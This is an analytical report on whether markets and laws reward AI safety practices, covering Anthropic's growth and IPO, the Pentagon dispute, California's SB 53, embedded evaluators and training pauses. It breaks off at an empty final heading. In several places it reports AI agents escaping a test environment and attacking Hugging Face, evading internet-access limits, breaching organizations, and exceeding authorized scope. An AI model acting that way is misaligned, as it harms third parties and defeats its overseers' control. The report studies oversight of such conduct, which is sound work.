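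Anthropic's sales also appear to have held up after its product was misused. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that in September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to attack roughly 30 targets, a few of them successfully. Anthropic earned $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025. The attack harmed its targets more than Anthropic's paying customers, some of whom may have been reassured that the company detected it.

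### Staff, investors and insurers

Researchers can judge a developer's safety work better than most customers can. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers in technology, found in its *State of Talent Report* (2025) that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. For moves from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, the ratio was nearly eleven to one. If researchers prefer careful employers, their choices could select strongly for safer companies, because a few skilled people can make a large difference to a model.

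SignalFire's explanations included autonomy for researchers and flexible work, which have little to do with safety. Anthropic was also a smaller company hiring quickly from larger ones, which would produce a lopsided flow of staff whatever people thought of its policies. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers respond to public ratings especially when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. Recruitment would then give companies a reason to improve their practices, even if it did little to help the careful ones grow.

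Before Anthropic sold shares to the public, commentators expected its principles to deter some investors. It is a public benefit corporation, legally required to balance shareholders' interests against the long-term benefit of humanity. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lower the share price. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* predicted that analysts might call the company too slow and too safe if OpenAI released a stronger model.

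Demand was strong anyway. Anthropic priced the shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and raised $81.3 billion, the most in any initial public offering. The shares closed the first day at just over $97, as Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Investors were evidently willing to buy into a company with unusual duties to the public, but its growth would have attracted them even if they cared nothing about safety. In June they had also put a then-record $75 billion into SpaceX, which owns xAI. Because SpaceX also has rocket and satellite businesses, that is a poor test of what investors thought of xAI's safety record.

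Anthropic itself may have doubted that investors would reward caution. Mowshowitz thinks the company used its filing to play down the danger and its willingness to make significant sacrifices for safety. He also jokes that Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically if AI kills everyone. No investor can profit from having backed the careful company in a disaster that nobody survives, so share prices don't reflect that risk.

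Smaller disasters could affect share prices, but not necessarily in favour of careful companies. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any developer's model could bring public backlash and regulation on the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The chemical industry had the same problem. If every company's shares fall together, a careful company gains no advantage over the one that caused the accident.

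Public shareholders can't vote out Anthropic's safety policies. Its seven co-founders together control 50.1% of the ordinary votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic may face more pressure from its spending commitments than from its shareholders. The Tech Portal reports commitments of about $895 billion for purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. At the end of September, Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments.

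Most of these costs would continue during a pause, while revenue from customers who pay by use could fall. At the share sale, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to train and release models safely, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Growth has given Anthropic more money to keep that promise, but also much larger expenses to cover if keeping it reduces sales.

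Insurers could in principle charge careless developers more, as they do with nuclear operators, but they set premiums from past losses, and there are few AI losses to study. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies. When insurers exclude a risk, careful companies get no discount for reducing it.

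### The dispute with the Defense Department

A government buyer may value safety differently from a private one, and the clearest case so far went against the company that imposed limits. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the department would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Negotiations failed, and in February 2026 the government accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk.

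Anthropic challenged two designations in separate courts. In August, a judge in San Francisco ruled one unlawful, finding that the Pentagon had punished the company for its criticism. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but said the law depended on what the company does, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks.

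Anthropic's measurable losses were modest. The whole contract was worth about 0.6% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. By June, the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). The ruling also lets the department bar defence contractors from using Claude in their work for it, which could cost Anthropic more than the contract, though other federal agencies can still buy the model. Any gain in sales is harder to measure. Revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the dispute became public, but it was already growing very fast. Standing up to the Pentagon may have impressed some customers and researchers, but nobody has separated this effect from the product's appeal.

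The limits did not stop the department from using AI, because it had other suppliers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all moved away from earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, while xAI and Mistral were seeking defence partnerships. Anthropic was therefore a willing military supplier that wanted two exceptions. The department's response gave rivals a reason not to ask for the same exceptions.

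The disputed limits were not safeguards against the severe risks that safety frameworks cover. But the court's reasoning could matter for those safeguards too, since developers train models to refuse dangerous requests in much the same way. A buyer who wants to use a model for any lawful purpose may see a built-in refusal as a defect. A government buyer, unlike an ordinary customer, can also restrict what other companies buy.

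### What safeguards cost

The best measurements are of Anthropic's classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues reported that an early version increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and led it to refuse an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests, or about one in 260.

That computing cost could have been substantial. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure. If half of that went to answering customers and every answer carried the 23.7% overhead, screening would have cost about 5% of revenue. For comparison, Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11% in the third quarter. The real cost was probably much lower, because the company uses its strictest safeguards only on its more capable models and has since made them cheaper. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes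 a system that gives every conversation a quick check and sends only the suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier. The system cut computing costs fortyfold compared with the paper's baseline classifier and refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

These results support the case for safety-minded leaders. In the race models, the cost of a precaution is fixed, but in this case one company paid for the research that made it cheap, and rivals can read that research. A safeguard that would have put the first company to adopt it at a disadvantage may therefore have little effect on later adopters.

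The cost of delay is harder to reduce. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic postponed training a powerful model over security concerns, but doesn't estimate what this cost. Anthropic's sales in October were running at nearly $7 billion a month. If a delayed model would have raised sales by a tenth, each month of delay would cost almost $700 million in sales.

If developers resist expensive practices, cheap ones should spread further. The record mostly fits:

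| Practice | Main cost | How far it has spread |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning responsibility for safety in a published framework | Staff time | All twelve published frameworks |
| Classifiers against bioweapons | Computing and wrongful refusals | Anthropic and, by its account, some other companies |
| Promising to halt development if safeguards fall short | Potentially months of sales | Eight of twelve frameworks in December 2025; leading developers have since weakened or dropped such promises |
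| Promising outside evaluators freedom to write what they find | Embarrassment | None of the twelve frameworks |

The last practice would take almost no computing power or staff time, so money can't be the only drawback that matters. Companies might publish a framework because it takes little money or effort, or because people can see it. To distinguish these motives, researchers would need to study easy, inexpensive practices that nobody outside the company can observe.

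### Better tests

Studying more companies would help most. A study would need about 85 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.3 between safety and growth, and there are far fewer frontier developers than that. Researchers could instead study the many smaller companies that build products on other developers' models. They would have to rate each company's safety before measuring its growth, or its success might influence the ratings. Even then, the result might not apply to frontier developers, whose worst failures would be much larger.

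Researchers could hold capability equal in an experiment by offering purchasing managers the same model under contracts that differ in price, data security guarantees and the strength of independent tests for bioweapons risk. If managers pay more for data security but nothing extra for stronger bioweapons tests, the market rewards only the safety that protects customers.

A serious failure would be a harsher test of whether safer companies grow faster. Since Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, researchers have been able to compare their price with the wider market whenever news of an incident breaks. Changes in sales, compared with those of rivals, would be more informative, and they could come quickly because many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract. If customers move from the company responsible to more careful ones, competition is rewarding safety, but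 careful companies also lose out if sales fall across the industry.

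## Whether law changes which practices win

Customers pay little for protection against harms that fall on strangers, and companies have weakened several promises that became expensive to keep. Governments can make a practice compulsory, and the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require some developers to have safety frameworks, which were previously voluntary.

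### How a penalty changes the race

A fine reduces what a company gains by skipping a practice, and Han and colleagues' short race can be used to estimate roughly how large it must be. In their example with a 60% risk of disaster, an Unsafe developer always finishes ahead of a Safe one but keeps only 40% of the prize on average. Because it is 50% faster, it earns this in two-thirds of the time that a race between two Safe developers takes. In that time, a Safe developer racing other Safe ones would earn a third of a prize on average, since it wins half of its races. An expected fine above the difference, about 7% of the prize, would therefore stop anyone from abandoning precautions that everyone else takes.

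If all the developers are already Unsafe, each earns a fifth of the prize per race on average, and a lone Safe developer would earn nothing. The expected fine must therefore exceed a fifth of the prize before any developer gains by being the first to take precautions. Keeping an industry careful should thus require a smaller expected fine than reforming a careless one, which is an argument for legislating early.

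Law can also spread a practice to companies that did not copy it from others. Companies stopped voluntarily publishing frameworks after the Paris deadline, although four of the Future of Life Institute's nine companies still lacked one. But a statute has to define the practice it requires, which may leave companies little reason to try a different version that might work better.

### From voluntary frameworks to legal duties

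The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Stelling and colleagues explain that the developer can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, and that signatories must then give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The code, published in July 2025, lists four dangers that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines.

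California first considered a stricter bill, SB 1047. It would have required annual independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and its successor, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the new bill "very light-touch" in its analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, and Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that industry lobbying had weakened it.

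Even so, SB 53 made the frameworks a legal requirement for large developers, which must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one under the California Legislature's *California § 22757.12* (2025). They must also review it every year and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Brookings estimates that the law covers five to eight companies.

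New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, is similar.

| Law | Threshold for the framework duty | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations in training (presumption of systemic risk) | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, and annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates | $1 million per violation |
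| New York RAISE Act | The same as California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois's SB 315 will add annual independent audits from 2028. It was the first law in the country to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

The American fines are tiny compared with the sums at stake. Even at the lower press estimate of $50 billion a year, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. In Han and colleagues' example, if the prize in a race were worth $1 billion, the expected fine would have to exceed about $67 million to remove the temptation. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of revenue, would be roughly $400 million for OpenAI in 2025. That could be enough, but only if the company thought a fine of that size was likely. SB 1047's 10% fine could also have been enough for a model that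 cost more than about $670 million in computing.

### What companies changed

The state laws have not obviously led to many new frameworks. Companies had published all twelve before Newsom signed SB 53, and five months after it took effect, Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek still had none. Mistral and Z.ai are probably too small for California's revenue test. Alibaba is easily large enough, but the law would apply only if it had trained a model above the computing threshold, and California might struggle to enforce a judgment against it. EU law has no revenue test, so it can cover Mistral. However, the code requires companies to give their full frameworks to the AI Office, not to the public, so outsiders may not see every framework that European law has prompted.

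Anthropic and OpenAI, which already had frameworks, responded to SB 53 by writing additional documents. ZwillGen, a law firm, had expected the law to make developers gather their policies into one framework and perhaps add detail. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy. OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework when it wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for regulators. A company with two documents can try to keep its more ambitious promises out of the one it can be fined for violating, though no court has tested whether that works.

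European rules may also explain why Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list of dangers in September 2025, after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own. The code had listed manipulation in July, and Google had agreed to sign it.

It is too early to tell whether the laws have made frameworks more or less specific overall. SaferAI's scores date from December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so scoring the frameworks again would allow a comparison. The best-known retreats have other plausible causes, since xAI weakened its wording before SB 53 became law, and Anthropic was already discussing its rewrite by then.

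### The reward for vagueness

SB 53 allows the state to fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for making weak promises in it. A company therefore takes on more legal risk by promising to stop training at a measurable threshold than by promising to "consider appropriate measures". Stelling and colleagues note, however, that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

Larger fines would make this worse if nothing else changed. Suppose a company thinks it has a 10% chance of breaking a promise in the coming year. If the fine is $1 million, the promise has an expected cost of $100,000, which a large developer might accept for the goodwill it brings. If the fine is $400 million, the expected cost is $40 million, and the company's lawyers will want the promise removed.

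A dispute in February 2026 showed how unclear wording can help a developer accused of breaking the law. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex* safety report, OpenAI treated a model as High capability in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution and without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 because the company did not appear to have put in place the safeguards its framework called for against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages safety research. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026).

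OpenAI read its framework as requiring the safeguards only if the model could also work independently over long periods. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* points out that OpenAI said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Outsiders can't easily prove that a company ignored a condition nobody can measure. The ambiguity was probably accidental, since OpenAI wrote the framework months before SB 53 became law. But anyone revising such a document now has a reason to keep it similarly ambiguous.

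The same framework caused another argument in July, after OpenAI's experimental agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that at least one model appeared to have met the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI is supposed to have safeguards in place before it continues development.

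### Minimum content and audits

One remedy is for legislators to specify what a framework must contain, such as thresholds that an outsider can check or a named person with authority to stop a release. SB 53 lists topics a framework must cover, including how a company defines its thresholds, but lets the company decide how demanding to be. In this respect it is closer to METR's test, which checks whether a framework covers a subject, than to SaferAI's, which measures how much a company promises. Legislators would not have to invent the requirements, because a framework that combined the best promises already made by the twelve companies would score three times as high as the median one.

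The European code partly does this. The AI Office can compare a framework with the code's criteria, so a vague framework may itself fail to comply.

Audits are the other main proposal. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face attack, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend by 16 November 2026 how to require independent verification of frameworks and external safety evaluators at AI companies. An auditor can discover that a company ignored its policy, but if the policy requires very little, an honest auditor will report that the company complied. Illinois's audits will therefore be more useful if frameworks have to meet a minimum standard.

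Audit findings also need to have consequences. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside evaluators can't change companies' behaviour by themselves, and that companies should have to fix the deficiencies evaluators find. The chemical industry's experience supports her, since mandatory certification under its Responsible Care programme had no detectable effect on accidents.

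### Enforcement after the Hugging Face attack

SB 53's reporting rules failed their first prominent test, the Hugging Face attack. The law requires developers to report a few kinds of serious events, including a loss of control that causes death or injury. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials said the attack did not meet the threshold. OpenAI disclosed its role although the law did not require it to.

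California is suing OpenAI under older laws and is not seeking SB 53's fines of up to $1 million. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI in October (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state wants court orders restricting OpenAI's conduct, repayment of any improper gains, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

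The unfair competition and nuisance claims create different incentives. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI competed unfairly by misleading the public about how securely it tested models and by failing to follow its own internal policies. A company that had promised less could defend itself against that claim more easily, so the claim gives developers another reason to keep their commitments vague. The nuisance claim concerns the danger that OpenAI's testing created, regardless of what the company had said about it. If courts accept such nuisance claims, a developer can't protect itself by writing a weaker policy, and it has a reason to take precautions that no framework mentions.

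OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major developer has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The objection has some force, because penalizing one company does little to level competition if rivals doing the same thing go unpunished. A private suit covers more developers. SB 53 does not let private parties sue over noncompliance, but in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits use unfair competition law to seek an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. No court had ruled on the state's allegations when Bonta filed his case, and the Commission's power to fine is too new to judge.

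### The case against early rules

Detailed rules could lock in immature practices. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn that specific requirements quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking. They recommend starting with broad principles, because the risks are poorly understood and developers are better placed than regulators to invent safety practices. SB 53's definition of a reportable incident supports part of their warning. Legislators focused it on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, but the first major breakout involved stolen access.

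But Schuett and colleagues add the condition that regulators and third parties closely oversee how companies apply the principles. They also urge governments to build expertise quickly, since developers' incentives differ from the public interest. California adopted something like the broad principles without much of the oversight.

SB 53 is also flexible because it requires companies to explain how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". This benchmark can improve or weaken without new legislation. For example, if leading developers all drop a promise to pause, pausing is no longer part of the industry's consensus.

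Small companies could suffer if compliance requires a large legal department. Developers below SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold are exempt from its framework requirement, but smaller frontier developers still have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Differences between state laws are a broader concern. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation told CIO Dive that the more entrenched this patchwork becomes, the harder it will be for Congress to create a coherent national system.

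Developers in other countries may avoid California's rules altogether. A Chinese company that releases a downloadable model can reach American users without an office or sales in the state. This puts American companies at little disadvantage, since SB 53 mainly requires documents and reports. A law that forced them to delay releasing models would put them at a much greater disadvantage.

### Lobbying as a form of competition

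Companies also compete over what the law will require. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Meta, OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that state rules would be too burdensome and sought federal legislation to block them, while Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark stressed the need to protect the public. In September 2025, the month Newsom signed SB 53, Meta began an effort to support candidates who shared its views on AI laws.

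A company that already follows a practice has a commercial reason to want it required by law, because its rivals would then bear the cost too. Anthropic's support for regulation is consistent with both this motive and a sincere concern for safety. SB 53 probably gave Anthropic little advantage, since the other leading American developers already had frameworks. Support for a rule that costs Anthropic more than its competitors would be better evidence of sincerity.

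OpenAI changed its position after the Hugging Face attack. In August 2026, it became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face attack but not an agent seizing control of OpenAI's own systems, which Bonta alleges has also happened. OpenAI did, however, separately call for stronger internal security.

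OpenAI was by then already under pressure to adopt such monitoring, so a legal requirement would mostly have added costs for rivals that had not adopted it. OpenAI also describes state laws as a possible foundation for a national standard, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In September it backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require developers to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company with access to its internal models, data and staff.

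Federal action could also remove the state requirements. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order discouraging state regulation of AI. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called the administration's approach "outrageous" because the federal government was discouraging state rules without passing any of its own (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). While the dispute continues, a company that expects Congress to override the states has a reason to do the paperwork and put off more expensive changes to its routines.

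## Whether practices spread fast enough to keep pace with capability

A safety practice, whether voluntary or compulsory, helps little if developers adopt it after the danger has changed. Cultural evolution usually takes generations. In Assadi's example, farming took thousands of years to become nearly universal, and King and Lenox needed ten years of data to judge the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. AI models gain new abilities in months, so if developers settled on good practices as slowly as older industries did, the models those practices were meant for would no longer be in use.

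Companies can copy a safety practice without waiting for a careless rival to fail. OpenAI, for example, published its safety framework three months after Anthropic published the first one. But developers can copy a practice within months without knowing whether it works, and finding out may still take years. The industry's response to the incidents of summer 2026 shows how fast developers now copy practices and how much they know about them at the time.

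### A clock for capability

METR's time horizon is a common measure of how fast models improve. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimates the length of task, in human time, that a model can complete half the time. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 4 hours and 49 minutes, then the longest horizon on record, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon's doubling time at 131 days since 2023, or 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are about four months.

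Completing a task half the time is a low standard for important work. At an 80% success rate, Opus 4.5's horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. METR's range for the model's 50% horizon extended past 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited test data. By May 2026, METR considered any estimate above 16 hours unreliable, and the best models had reached that length. A longer horizon also doesn't make a model proportionally more dangerous. Doublings are therefore more useful as a unit of time than as a measure of how much more safety work a developer needs to do.

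### Embedded evaluation before the pledges

Embedded evaluators address a weakness in the usual outside tests, which examine a model shortly before release. In January 2025, METR argued that such tests did not manage risk adequately, because models can be dangerous before they are released. In March 2026, it published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff attacked part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents.

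OpenAI ran a similar trial from 21 July to 11 August, with one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI had someone accompany the researchers on site, and their company-issued devices never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had redacted.

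By then OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack involved an unreleased model, so it was the kind of danger METR had warned about. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, later wrote that testing a model's final version could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organizations during evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported.

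METR and Redwood also investigated the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that their planned two days at OpenAI became six, spread over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they said that when writing and redacting the report, they took into account the risk that developers would stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. Evaluators who depend on invitations have a reason to be tactful, even when the company has no veto.

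### From the pledge to the first contracts

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for the industry to slow down and proposing a three-part plan. Anthropic committed on its own to the first part, permanent employee-level access for outside evaluators, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same commitment for OpenAI that day (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Amodei also wanted evaluators to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

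Negotiating the details was harder. The Indian Express, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal would have stopped anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but make it harder for evaluators to learn which company's safeguards work best. More than 200 researchers signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

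Anthropic reached an agreement first. On 15 October, it announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems, as CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports. METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. In the lowest, evaluators do narrow reviews and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is working on those terms to review the chemical and biological weapons section of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Faculty, an Accenture-owned AI business, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, in September, but that partnership was still at an early stage a month later.

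OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on 16 November:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. It sets its own priorities within the agreed access, and has preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again.
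- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check whether trained models behave as intended.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz thinks all four are credible partners but that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

### Access pledged and access granted

Apollo's terms are the best documented of the four. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes the limits on Apollo's access, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* covers METR's position at Anthropic.

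| | September pledges | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Permanent (Anthropic) | No end date reported | Four months |
| Internal systems | Employee-level | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams have | Material relevant to agreed claims, models and periods |
| Talking to staff | As an employee could | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
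| Off limits | – | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | What OpenAI withholds for security, trade secrets or technical reasons |
| Publication | Key findings free of the company's editorial control | No veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions | OpenAI can't redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable; Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

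Anthropic has come close to its pledge, at least with METR, but OpenAI has not. Apollo called for "employee-equivalent access" in September and for persistent access two days later, and it got neither. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something.

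Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none could read its internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also quotes Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's former technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak is well informed but not neutral, since OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

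Even so, OpenAI's November terms improve on its summer trial, which did not let evaluators disclose redactions independently. Two leading developers have now accepted versions of the editorial freedom that no safety framework promised in December 2025. This counts against the institutional view, but the companies still choose their assessors, and OpenAI decides which of its staff Apollo may question.

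The number of evaluators may matter as much as their rights. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams, rotating staff and processes examined over decades. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. John Strand, who runs another security firm, welcomed the agreement and hoped it would become standard among developers.

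METR has since published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report. It had already been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year, so the new reviews don't show what embedding has added.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have embedded evaluators by early December, though all three have said or done something related.

Google DeepMind tried a different form of outside testing. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a cryptographically secure test environment that protects both the tester's questions and the developer's model weights. According to *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks* (Abdullahi, 2026), the pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a lightweight model well behind Google's best. The method could stop a developer from training a model on the test questions,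 but it would not show an evaluator how the company trains its models or uses them internally, as embedded access is meant to do.

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said that Amodei's essay pointed in the right direction but that the details needed work. Google DeepMind and Meta have let METR assess their risks in earlier pilots, according to METR's *Featured Research*. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participants in one round in early 2026 shared their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. They approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Google and Meta could therefore build on practices they have already tried.

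Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has declined to coordinate with the rest of the industry on safety standards and thinks each company should make sure its own products are safe. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, praised an essay by posting "Dario is right". Days later he proposed that developers, including three or four Chinese ones, test one another's models before release, as Rubio-Licht reported. The praise did not commit him to anything, and mutual testing would require rivals to agree to it.

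### Pauses and withheld models

OpenAI was the first to announce a pause in training after the summer's incidents. On 18 August, it said it had imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning intended for deployment, according to Axios, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

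OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. This time the pause covered all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

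These decisions are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the race argument, in which no developer can risk stopping while rivals continue. Anthropic paused some of its work six months after version 3.0 of its policy removed its obligation to do so. But each company was responding to failures of its own systems, and the summer pauses lasted only weeks. The decisions show that a developer can bear a short delay right after a serious failure, but they are little evidence about a long delay to prevent a harm that hasn't happened yet.

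OpenAI's September pause did not spread across the industry either. Google announced its new flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, but released it only to vetted cybersecurity experts, much as Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos Preview to a few trusted organizations. The Standard's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* also reports that the US government had briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models in June and had then set up a voluntary vetting process. Restricted release has therefore spread further than pausing, but Google could have been following Anthropic, responding to the government, or both. A company also gives up less by restricting release than by pausing, because it can keep developing the model and sell it more widely later.

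### The White House accord and the planned standards body

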